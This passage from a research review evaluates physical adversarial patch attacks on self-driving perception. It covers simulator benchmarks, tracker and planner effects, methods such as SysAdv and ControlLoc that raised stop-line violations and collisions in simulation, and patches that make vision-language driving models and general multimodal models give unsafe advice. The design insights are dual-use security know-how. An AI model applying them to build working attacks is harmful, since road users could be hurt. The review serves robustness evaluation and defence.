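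Tests on small self-driving cars can include some of this movement. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked such cars by altering camera images in software, interfering with data and timing, and projecting false lane lines onto the track. None of the attacks used a printed patch. Each run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack, and they repeated each attack ten times. The same design would suit printed patches, because the normal driving in each run provides a baseline.

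However, the cars drove at only 1 to 2 metres per second. Above 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h), their steering became unsteady even without an attack, which made the effects of an attack harder to distinguish.

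## Simulated and reconstructed scenes

A simulator lets researchers keep a patch in place while changing the camera position or the weather, so they can measure the effect of each change separately, which they can't do with a fixed set of photographs. Most researchers use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a video game engine, with towns, vehicles, pedestrians and adjustable weather. CARLA can let a driving system steer the simulated car, but many patch benchmarks use it only to produce labelled images for a detector.

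Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, showed how placing a patch inside a simulated scene improves on pasting it onto a finished image. A pasted patch stayed bright in the shaded part of a pavement. When they attached the patch to an object in the scene instead, the CARLA simulator gave it the same shadows and reflections as everything else. They also tested a defence that removes a patch by masking the static background of a video. It worked with a stationary camera but failed once the camera moved slightly. They could make this comparison by changing one setting in the simulator, whereas outdoors they would have had to film the scene again.

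### Detector benchmarks in CARLA

An early CARLA benchmark, *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023), covered three detectors and three attacks. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, tested 48 detectors and collected 23 attacks on cars, people and traffic signs. In their main test, they rendered 7,200 images for each attack, combining ten weather conditions, five distances, eight directions around the object and two camera heights with several objects and locations. They define the attack success rate (ASR) as the relative fall in recall $R$:

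$$ASR=1-\frac{R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}}}$$

If recall falls from 80% to 60%, the ASR is 25%. The ASR is negative if the pattern makes an object easier to detect, which happened with some attacks on the detection of people.

The attacks lowered detectors' average recall by up to 50% for cars but by less than 20% for people. Most of the attacks on cars cover the whole body with a pattern optimised in 3D, while most of those on people use flat patches, so the figure for cars is weak evidence about patches. Ten attacks on people had median ASRs of 0% to 7% across the 48 detectors, and the four optimised on INRIA had medians of 2% to 7%.

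These rates are far lower than those on still photographs, but Lian and colleagues reused published patterns rather than optimising new ones against each detector. The results therefore show that existing patches transfer poorly to other detectors and conditions. An attacker who optimised a patch for one of these detectors might succeed much more often.

The same applies to traffic signs. The largest drop in recall for any attack and detector was 7.4 percentage points, when stickers by Eykholt and colleagues lowered YOLOv8's recall from 94.2% to 86.8%. Eykholt's team had designed the stickers to make a small classifier misread a sign, so there was little reason to expect them to hide the sign from a modern detector.

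The tests on cars included random noise as a control, and the noise alone lowered detection accuracy considerably. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 77.2% for ordinary cars, 37.5% for cars covered in noise and 14.1% for cars covered in ACTIVE, the strongest pattern. Four of the eight attacks lowered accuracy less than the noise did. On YOLOv8, noise lowered mAP from 92.9% to 79.1% and ACTIVE lowered it to 76.1%, so optimising the pattern reduced mAP by only three more points.

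Lian and colleagues suggest that varied weather, light and distance make attacks less effective than the original papers reported. When they left out night, rain, snow, fog and long distances, YOLOv7 scored 41% on cars with the ACTIVE attack, close to the published 42%. With the full range of conditions, its mAP was 76.2%. But another detector, PVT, scored 51% in the easier conditions and 35.5% in the full range. If these scores are comparable, the harder conditions weakened the attack on YOLOv7 but may have strengthened it on PVT.

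In *CARLA-GEAR* (2024), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues instead optimised each patch for a particular place and network. They built nine scenes with large roadside billboards and one with a patch on the back of a truck. For each scene, they rendered the same test images with the optimised patch, a random patch and no patch, which separates the effect of the pattern from that of the billboard. Other researchers have reused these scenes, including for the tests in *Embodied Active Defense* (2024).

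The attacks were about equally strong in five mild weather settings. Nesti and colleagues left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained on such images. They also found that the detectors' mAP hardly fell even when the patch's effect was obvious in the images. They think mAP is a poor measure of these attacks, in part because CARLA labels objects in too much detail, including some that are partly hidden.

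For the test sets in Armory, a toolkit for evaluating attacks and defences, *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports missed objects and false boxes as well as mAP. The table shows results for undefended detectors before and after the stronger of two patch attacks.

| Test set | mAP | Objects missed | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street level, colour camera | 79% → 38% | 16% → 40% | 4.1 → 42.6 |
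| Street level, colour and depth | 90% → 50% | 3% → 21% | 1.0 → 22.6 |
| Overhead, colour camera | 60% → 4% | 42% → 81% | 3.6 → 54.1 |
| Overhead, colour and depth | 58% → 19% | 39% → 72% | 0.8 → 15.8 |

At street level, the colour-camera detector still found most objects but drew about ten times as many false boxes. Whether that would make a car brake depends on the boxes' confidence scores and how long the boxes last. Each street-level set has only 20 test images and each overhead set has 15, so a few images could change the figures noticeably.

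Zhu and colleagues also used CARLA to test their AdvAD patch. They put it on the back and sides of trucks, which suit a flat patch, and took images from several viewpoints. Their example images show misplaced bounding boxes and false detections. Zhu and colleagues report no success rates, so the test shows only that the patch can work from some simulated viewpoints.

### Rebuilding a real place

Artists designed CARLA's towns, so a detector may react differently to them than to a real street. AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang's method, instead starts from photographs of a real scene from many positions. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small 3D shapes, each with a position, size, colour and opacity. The software draws the scene from a new viewpoint by projecting the shapes onto the image and blending them.

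An existing attack generates the patch and optimises it for a single view of the object, called the anchor view. AdvScene then has to add the patch to the 3D scene from this one image of the patch. It recolours the shapes already on the object's surface and adds smaller ones for the patch's fine detail. In one test, leaving out the added shapes raised the average colour error inside the patch from 0.127 to 0.333.

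Many 3D arrangements could look right from the anchor view, including a patch floating in front of the sign. To keep the patch on the sign, AdvScene fits a plane to the visible surface and keeps the new shapes close to it. It also penalises any change outside the patch, in the anchor view and in other views. When Yuan and Zhang removed the surface constraint, the patch matched the anchor view slightly better, but depth errors in other views increased.

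They use the finished scene to measure the patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which it works:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

Here $\theta$ describes one view by the camera's position relative to the object, the direction the camera points and its lens settings. $\Theta$ is the set of all views under test, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds in that view and 0 if it fails. Unlike a single success rate, the envelope shows which views the attack succeeds in. A patch that works in half the views might work everywhere within ten metres and nowhere beyond, or in scattered views at every distance.

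### Comparing rendered and printed patches

Yuan and Zhang tested AdvScene on seven real scenes, each with one object. Three were road signs, and four were household or office items such as a laptop and a book. For each object, they made a patch intended to make an image classifier output a chosen wrong label. They printed the patch, attached it and took photographs from many positions, with about 305 images per scene on average. They then rendered AdvScene's version of each scene from the same camera positions and ran the same classifier on the photographs and the renderings.

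For comparison, they warped a flat image of the patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a render of the clean scene. The table shows the share of images in which the classifier gave the attacker's label. At an angle of 0°, the camera faces the object directly.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat warping | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
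| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the difference between the rendered and physical ASR. Over all images, agreement is 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for flat warping. Flat warping's figure is high only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Warping underestimated the patch's success from the front and at long range, and overestimated it by almost 60 points in close, oblique views, where the patch almost never worked.

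AdvScene's overall agreement of 99.30% also overstates how closely it matches the printed patch, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. When agreement is calculated for each of the eight combinations of distance and angle and then averaged with equal weight, it is about 94% for AdvScene and 81% for warping, so AdvScene is still clearly better. Even perfect agreement on the success rate would not prove that the rendered and printed patches succeeded in the same images.

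The results from oblique views are also puzzling. At more than 45 degrees, the printed patch almost never worked within one metre but worked in two thirds of images at one to three metres. Yuan and Zhang don't report how many images or objects each row includes, so the difference may come from one or two objects, and the failure at close range may not hold for oblique views in general.

AdvScene overestimated the patch's success by 15 to 17 points at distances beyond three metres. These distances matter most for driving, because a car at normal speed has to recognise a stop sign from well beyond the range in which AdvScene proved accurate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and the camera position have more effect when the object covers fewer pixels, so they rely mainly on near and medium distances in their later tests.

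### How quickly a patch stops working

Yuan and Zhang then applied AdvScene to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from all around, and to 28 driving scenes with traffic signs recorded by Waymo. They varied nine properties of the view, including distance, viewing angle, zoom and the object's position in the image. They tested each property at 91 values, with three slightly different versions of each, giving 2,457 views per scene. They varied only one property at a time, whereas distance and viewing angle change together as a car approaches a roadside sign.

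A model fails in many views even without a patch, so for most attacks Yuan and Zhang report the attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the rate without it.

On CO3D, patches meant to produce a chosen label worked best near the anchor view, and their success fell sharply as the camera moved closer, further away or to the side. Rotating the image had less effect because the patch kept its shape and size. Attacks that only had to cause any wrong label, or hide the object from a detector, worked over a wider range of views but also weakened away from the anchor view. Yuan and Zhang plot these results as curves and do not give a single number for the size of the fall.

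The tests on the Waymo scenes covered only hiding attacks, against the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The effect faded faster than on CO3D as the camera moved away from the anchor view, and it was often stronger on one side of that view than on the other. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the sign turns further from view only when the camera moves in one direction. The two detectors were also vulnerable over different ranges of viewpoints, so comparing them from a single viewpoint could rank them wrongly.

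Some of this fragility arises because the team made the patches from a single view with artificial variations, whereas an attacker could photograph a sign from many distances, as Eykholt and colleagues did. Without the variations, the patches had almost no effect beyond the anchor view. Adding changes in angle, scale and position made the envelope much wider, but adding only blur, noise or lower camera resolution hardly helped. Larger patches worked more often but failed in the same kinds of view. A determined attacker could therefore probably achieve wider envelopes than those measured.

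A similar caution applies to the test of whether patches transfer between scenes. The team moved a patch made for a book in one scene to a book in another, where it produced the attacker's label little more often than when there was no patch. But the toaster sticker by Brown and colleagues, which was optimised over many images, did work in unfamiliar scenes.

### What remains unvalidated

| | CARLA benchmarks | AdvScene |
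|---|---|---|
| Scene | Computer-generated towns | Real places rebuilt from photographs |
| Light and weather | Adjustable | As in the original photographs |
| Moving traffic | Available | Mostly absent |
| Check against the same printed patch | None in these benchmarks | Seven scenes, one classifier |

The main evidence for CARLA's realism is how its images look. Lian and colleagues ask readers to pick out the simulated images from a set, then reveal that all of them are simulated. But an image can convince a person and still affect a neural network differently from a photograph. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a clear difference between CARLA's images and real ones, and had to adjust three of their networks to cope with it. The same team's earlier study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, used both simulated billboards and a real one. The real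 billboard carried a different patch, optimised on photographs of the city, so the results don't show whether one patch works equally well in both settings. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects CARLA to physical cars but does not compare success rates between the two.

AdvScene has better evidence for its treatment of viewing angle at close range, but it does not model changing light, shadows, weather or motion blur. Light is a serious omission because it affected patches more than angle did in both REAP and the indoor tests by Schack and colleagues. CARLA can vary the light, but these benchmarks don't test whether a printed patch would respond to it as the simulated one does.

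AdvScene's physical validation also didn't cover the conditions of its driving test. The physical test used a classifier, attacks aimed at a chosen label and mostly short distances, while the Waymo test used detectors, hiding attacks and roadside signs. Yuan and Zhang limit the method to flat patches that don't change after the attacker puts them up. The models they test process one image at a time, without tracking, radar, laser scanning or vehicle control. A gap in the envelope might give a car enough time to recognise a sign and stop, but AdvScene cannot test this because the detector's output doesn't affect the scene.

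## Patches tested against complete driving software

AdvScene and the CARLA image benchmarks measure only the output of a single model. In a car, that output goes to a tracker, and the planner normally brakes only for objects the tracker has confirmed. A few studies have followed a patch's effect through these later stages, mostly in simulation.

### How a tracker handles missed frames

A tracker keeps a record, called a track, of each object's position and speed. It creates a track once the detector has found the object in $H$ consecutive frames, so that a stray false detection doesn't make the car brake. It deletes the track after $R$ consecutive misses, and during those misses it estimates the object's position from its earlier movement. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) followed recommendations from tracking research and set $H$ to 0.2 seconds and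 $R$ to two seconds, which is 6 detections and 60 misses at 30 frames a second. Wang and colleagues list much shorter limits for two open-source driving systems, with 4 detections and 6 misses for Baidu's Apollo and 3 and 5 for Autoware.

Suppose a patch makes the detector miss a sign in 90% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that a given run of $R$ frames contains only misses is $0.9^R$:

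$$0.9^{6}\approx 53\%,\qquad 0.9^{40}\approx 1.5\%$$

On average, it takes about 9 frames to get six misses in a row and about 670 to get forty. At 20 frames a second, that is less than half a second for six misses and 33 seconds for forty, by which time the car would normally have passed the sign. The same miss rate can therefore be dangerous with one tracker and harmless with another.

Jia and colleagues concluded that a hiding attack needs a success rate above 98% to defeat a tracker with $R=60$, because a single detection in 60 frames resets the count of missed frames. Later papers repeat this figure, but it is only a rough guide because an attack's successes may be consecutive. A patch can also prevent the track from starting, so $R$ matters only if the tracker registered the sign before the patch took effect. If the detector finds a sign in only 10% of frames, independently, the chance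 that it finds the sign in all of four given frames is 1 in 10,000.

Real misses are not always independent from one frame to the next. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, contrasts errors caused by rain, which may be independent between frames, with errors caused by a car's reflective surface, which persist. Errors caused by a patch are more like the persistent kind. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports a test on driving models that use language, in which failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames.

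Whether a detector's misses are clustered can matter more than its average miss rate. If a detector misses an object in half of all frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the object in six given consecutive frames is 1.6%. If it still misses the object in half of all frames, but each miss has a 95% chance of being followed by another, that chance is 39%.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested this effect without patches in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. In their simulation, Apollo's planning software followed another car to a red light while they varied the share of detections removed and the length of the gaps between detections. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but no rarer above that. The length of the longest gap had a much larger effect. With short gaps, the car could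 avoid a collision even when the detection rate was low. Neither mAP nor an average attack success rate (ASR) measures the length of these gaps.

### Printed stop signs and a simulated car

The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which reported the 71.2% success rate discussed at the start, applied this kind of test to patches. They printed full-size stop signs carrying three published attacks: RP2, from Eykholt's team, and the later SIB and FTE. Earlier researchers had often driven straight at the sign, but Wang and colleagues put it at the roadside and filmed it from the driving lane. They ran the detectors on at least 400 frames from each of nine distance bands between 45 and 4 metres.

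They then used the detection rates to simulate a car's driving. In each frame, the simulator randomly either gave the tracker the sign's true position or withheld it, according to the detection rate measured at that distance. The rest of the software was a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car made ten runs per condition at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 km/h), which are common speeds on roads with stop signs.

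The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, with each distance band weighted equally. The figures for clean signs are calculated from the study's detection rates.

| Attack and detector | Clean sign missed | Patched sign missed (published ASR) | Runs crossing the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 66% | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 44% | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 44% | 53.3% | 0% |
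| FTE, YOLOv5 | 26% | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

The published success rates average about 45%, yet the car never crossed the stop line. Part of this difference arises because the success rates include signs that the detectors would have missed without a patch. The patches raised the miss rate by only 5 to 15 percentage points. The low figure for Faster R-CNN may understate the SIB attack's effectiveness, because Wang and colleagues used sign images supplied by the attack's inventors but probably a differently trained version of the detector.

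### Why the distance of a miss matters

A car must register a sign before it comes within its braking distance, which at speed $v$ and constant deceleration $a$ is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

| Speed | Hard braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

Wang and colleagues give braking distances of about 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph, which correspond to hard braking. Missing the sign at closer range doesn't matter if the car has already started to brake. Missing it at long range matters little if the detector wouldn't have found a sign without a patch there either. Wang and colleagues call the distances in between the system-critical range.

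The SIB attack on YOLOv3 shows how a patch can fail in this range. At 30 mph, the car had to register the sign at least 15 metres away. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector found the patched sign in 90.4% of frames. At 20 frames a second, the camera records about seven frames over those five metres, so four consecutive detections are likely. The detector mostly missed the sign from further away, where the misses counted towards the average but didn't stop the tracker from registering the sign in time.

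Shen and colleagues had found a similar gap in an earlier test run entirely in simulation. They tested RP2, SIB and a third attack, ShapeShifter, at speeds of 10 to 30 mph in varied light and weather. Their tracker processed 20 frames a second and needed 4 detections to create a track and 40 consecutive misses to delete it. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. With ShapeShifter at 10 mph, the car ran the stop line in every trial with two of the three versions of the driving software and in none with the third. It never did so at 15 mph or above. RP2 and SIB never caused a violation.

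Shen and colleagues explain that the tracker had already registered the sign from further away and kept it in memory when the attack began to work. Forty frames last two seconds, in which a car travels 9 metres at 10 mph but 27 metres at 30 mph. At higher speeds, the car is therefore much closer to the sign, or already braking, by the time the track can expire. Production cars may keep signs in memory for longer.

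They also compared their simulator with 20 real drives past a printed ShapeShifter sign at 10 mph. The detector's confidence changed similarly in both settings, with an average correlation of 0.75. This is modest support for the simulation, because confidence in any sign tends to change as the sign grows larger in the image. The correlation could be high even if the patch were stronger or weaker in the simulator than on the road.

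### How firm is the result of no violations?

The zero violation rates in the 2023 study depend partly on which runs are counted. Its main results show no violations with a clean sign at any of the three speeds. A later comparison, however, omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, because Wang and colleagues kept only conditions in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. The car evidently had trouble with clean signs in the omitted conditions, so those runs are weak evidence about the patches. Ten runs without a violation are also too few to rule out a true violation rate as high as about 26%.

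The braking rate also affected the results. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE test on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. The original attack still caused no violations with hard braking, but with gentle braking it caused them in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. Some of these violations might have happened without a patch. A gently braking car would have had to register the sign about 36 metres away, where the detector found even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames, and the comparison includes no runs with a clean sign.

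The simulation also dropped detections at random, whereas real misses and detections both cluster. Clustered misses might make a track with a short memory disappear more often on a road than in the simulation, but clustered detections make it easier to collect the $H$ consecutive detections needed to start a track. Without the original sequence of hits and misses, it isn't clear whether the simulation made the patches look weaker or stronger than they were.

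In the same study's pedestrian test, the simulated car hit a pedestrian whose T-shirt carried a patch from an existing attack in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. Wang and colleagues added the patch digitally to real video and published no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so it is unknown how much the patch contributed. Still, the lack of violations in the stop-sign test does not hold for every published patch.

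### Attacks designed for the whole system

Wang and colleagues thought that the stop-sign attacks failed partly because their designers had optimised them for the wrong mix of sign sizes. Let $L$ be the sign's width, $D$ its distance and $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels. The sign's width in the image is

$$s=\frac{fL}{D}.$$

If a car starts at distance $D_0$ and drives at a constant speed $v$ while its camera records $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size $s$ is

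$$F(s)=\frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0-\frac{fL}{s}\right),\qquad \frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta fL}{v\,s^2}.$$

A distant sign grows slowly in the image as a car approaches, so the camera records many frames in which it is small. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is $s$ pixels wide is proportional to $1/s^2$. Earlier attacks gave every size equal weight. For signs 30 to 416 pixels wide, equal weighting puts 8% of the training samples between 30 and 60 pixels, but the approaching car records 54% of its frames in that range.

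The redesigned attack, SysAdv, weights sign sizes by $1/s^2$ and restricts them to the system-critical range. A separate simulation compared two RP2 patches for YOLOv2, one optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide and one for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide. At 15 to 20 metres, the narrow-range patch hid the sign in 81% of frames and the wide-range patch in 1%. At 4 to 5 metres, the narrow-range patch hid it in 7% and the wide-range patch in 99%. A patch optimised for every distance may therefore perform worst in the system-critical range.

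The next table shows the share of runs in which the simulated car crossed the stop line after each change to the attack.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Weighted sizes | Restricted range | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
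| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Together, the changes raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. The 10% result also required an extra optimisation term that made the patch smoother. The attack was harder at lower speeds because the braking distance is shorter, so the patch has to keep working closer to the sign, where detectors are most reliable.

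The average miss rate for these three combinations of attack and detector rose much less, from 41–71% to 62–88%. Within the system-critical range, it roughly doubled or more, from 27–34% to 57–85%. The results also depended much less on the car's settings than those of the original attack. At 35 mph, the redesigned FTE patch caused violations in 90–100% of runs with every tracker and braking rate tested.

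Averages are even more misleading in the T-shirt results. On YOLOv5, redesigning the patch raised the average miss rate only from 53% to 56% but the collision rate from 23% to 80%. The new patch was less effective beyond 35 metres but much more effective between 10 and 20 metres. The two patches would appear almost equally dangerous on a benchmark that weighted all distances equally.

SysAdv is a white-box attack, and the evidence for its effect on driving comes from simulation. The study shows that the earlier attacks' failure did not reflect a general limit on printed patches, but it does not show how often a redesigned patch would work on a real car.

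### When a few bad frames are enough

Another attack, which Jia and colleagues called tracker hijacking, makes the tracker follow an object to the wrong place. For a frame or so, the detector places a car slightly to one side of its true position, and the tracker registers this as sideways movement. The detector then misses the car for a few more frames while the tracker continues the false movement. When the detector finds the car again, it may be too far from the predicted position for the tracker to match the two. The false track can persist for up to $R$ frames, and the real car needs $H$ new detections before it gets another track. Keeping undetected tracks for longer protects against hiding attacks but can prolong this error.

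Jia and colleagues tested the idea only on recorded video, using 20 clips from BDD100K, and found that changing two or three frames was usually enough. With three frames, hijacking succeeded almost every time, while a hiding attack succeeded at most about 25% of the time. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that Jia and colleagues set the false boxes by hand instead of producing them with a patch. When Ma, Wang and colleagues reproduced the patch method, it succeeded in about 21% of their digital tests and none of their physical tests.

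Their own attack, ControlLoc, displays its patch on a screen at the back of a vehicle because the image has to change between frames. They first tested it digitally on clips from BDD100K and KITTI, using every combination of four detectors and four trackers. An attack succeeded if the tracker could no longer match the vehicle to any existing track when the attack ended. On average, the attack succeeded on 98.1% of clips, and successful attacks needed 2.8 frames.

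For the physical test, the researchers mounted a 32-inch monitor on a real vehicle and filmed it from an approaching car. They recorded five videos for each of 72 combinations of position, light and background, then ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the recordings. The hijacking succeeded in 79% of videos, ranging from 73% at night to 87% on a cloudy day. The approaching car didn't drive itself, so this rate describes the detector and tracker together, without a planner or brakes.

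To estimate the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues put the displacements measured in the physical test into a simulated car running Apollo. If the vehicle ahead seems to move out of the lane, the car may drive into it. If a parked vehicle seems to move into the lane, the car may brake for no reason. The paper's abstract gives rates of 72.5% for collisions and 96.3% for needless emergency stops. The detailed results give 72.1% and 82.9%, so the figure for needless stops is uncertain. Neither error occurred without the attack.

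The collision rate may also overstate the risk. The description suggests that every simulated run started with a hijacked track, whereas in the physical test the attack that moves a vehicle out of the lane succeeded only 70.5% of the time. If so, the chance of a successful hijack followed by a collision would be about 51%. The outcome also depended on speed, since at 10 km/h the false track often expired before the car reached the vehicle ahead.

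ControlLoc requires white-box access to the detector. For the tracker, the attacker needs to know only how closely a new detection must overlap a track to count as a match. Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial driving system. Other sensors can limit the attack. When Apollo combined several sensors but relied mainly on the camera, the attack still succeeded in 76.8% of simulated runs. When Apollo relied mainly on a laser scanner, the scanner often corrected the error.

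Component scores can therefore overstate or understate an attack's effect on driving. RP2 had a published ASR of 71.2% but caused no stop-line violations. An attack that changes four frames of a ten-second approach filmed at 30 frames a second would have a frame-level ASR of at most 1.3%, even if it caused a collision.

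## Patch tests on end-to-end and vision-language driving models

In driving software such as Apollo, a patch's effect passes from the detector to the tracker to the planner, and researchers can measure it after each step. Some newer driving systems have no separate detector or tracker. An end-to-end model is a single neural network trained to turn camera images directly into a path. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the network combines the camera image with the car's speed and a navigation target, then predicts waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. A simple controller then steers the car along them.

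A vision-language model takes images and a written prompt and answers in text. Versions for driving describe the scene and recommend an action, such as braking for a pedestrian. A vision-language-action model also produces a path.

End-to-end and vision-language driving models don't have to draw boxes around objects, so a detection benchmark may have nothing to score. Researchers instead score the model's text, its planned path or the car's movement. A patch can also do harm without hiding anything, if the model detects a pedestrian but plans the wrong response.

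### How far these designs have reached cars on sale

Evidence of deployment comes mostly from companies. DeepRoute.ai, a supplier of driving software, reported in a press release, *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), that it had delivered driving systems for more than 250,000 production vehicles. The release also presents a vision-language-action model with 40 billion parameters, but does not claim that this model runs in those vehicles. *A New Era for NIO* (Beresford, 2026) describes a June software update, in promotional terms, as bringing end-to-end control to the Chinese carmaker's customers.

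NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion parameters, as a tool for developing driving systems. Developers can use it to train smaller models, critique their decisions or label data. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, the models suited to a car's own computer are compressed versions of it.

General-purpose language models were much further from use on roads. In October, Walford (2026) reported in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* that three researchers had connected such models to a rented Toyota Corolla, which lurched slowly through a cone course in a parking lot.

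End-to-end control had therefore probably reached some customers' cars by late 2026, but none of these sources shows that a car on sale used a model from the patch studies. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) does say that commercial-grade systems from Waymo and NVIDIA already include the type of planner attacked in the study. The works it cites for this are a method for predicting how other road users will move and a tool for generating training data, neither of which is evidence that a commercial car uses such a planner.

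### Scoring what a model writes

For *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, a team at Clemson University chose three research models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, from more than 20 candidates. All three rely on cameras alone and have public code, but they connect vision to language in different ways. The team tested them in two scenes in the CARLA simulator:

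- A car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses. A patch one metre square on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating.
- A car drives along a highway at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier. A patch two metres wide on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, towards the barrier.

The attack was black-box, so the team could query the models but not use their weights. The team took 8 to 12 frames from each approach, half a second apart, and counted a frame as a success if the model recommended the intended unsafe action. The last column of the table shows how often the model's description mentioned the pedestrian, first without the attack and then with it.

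| Model | Unsafe advice without attack | ASR, crosswalk | ASR, highway | ASR, combined | Pedestrian mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 92.3% → 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 89.7% → 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% → 48.2% |

The combined rates are too close to rank the models. OmniDrive has the lowest average, but it was the most vulnerable of the three between 10 and 25 metres, a range that matters for braking, where the attack succeeded in 82% to 91% of crosswalk frames.

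Mentions of the pedestrian are the closest equivalent here to a detector's score, but they are a crude measure. Software searched each description for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so "there is no pedestrian" would count as a detection. Even a correct mention did not guarantee safe advice. On the highway, Dolphins mentioned the barrier in 47.9% of attacked frames and recommended turning towards it in 79.2%. If both figures cover the same frames, it did both in at least 27% of them, and a test of detection alone would have counted those frames as correct.

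As described, the tests seem to be open-loop, although the team calls them closed-loop. The team collected frames until the car had passed the patch, but a car that followed the advice to turn right would have hit the barrier before then. The team also reports no collisions or changes of course. The success rates therefore measure how often the model gave unsafe advice, which a controller or emergency braking system might not have acted on.

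The reported length of the failures is also hard to reconcile with the set-up. LeapVAD gave unsafe advice for an average of 7.8 consecutive highway frames. The billboard becomes visible at about 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. At half-second intervals, that allows only about seven frames. The car may have slowed down, or the frames may have been closer together.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, the same group (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a patch made for one of these models works on the others. Transferred patches kept 73% to 91% of their original success rate. They produced the intended output in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames, compared with 78.5% to 89.1% on the models they were made for. This suggests that an attacker might not need to know which model a car uses. But neither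 study reports a test with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern in the same place, so any conspicuous poster could cause some of the shared effect.

*PhysPatch* (2026) also scored the models' text answers, but it tested 12 general multimodal models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guo, Jia and colleagues left out driving models such as Dolphins, which they consider too specialised to be representative. They used 992 single images from nuScenes and asked each model to describe the object most likely to affect the car's next decision. The attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the answer matched a stop sign that was not in the scene. The attack success rate ranged from 10.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-max to 40.3% on GPT-4o itself.

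These rates are weak evidence of how well printed stickers would work. Guo and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each image and changed each pixel by no more than about 6% of its range. A sticker has to work in many successive frames, and it normally replaces whatever it covers. They also tried the attack in ten real-world scenes, but they report this as a case study, with an example and no success rate.

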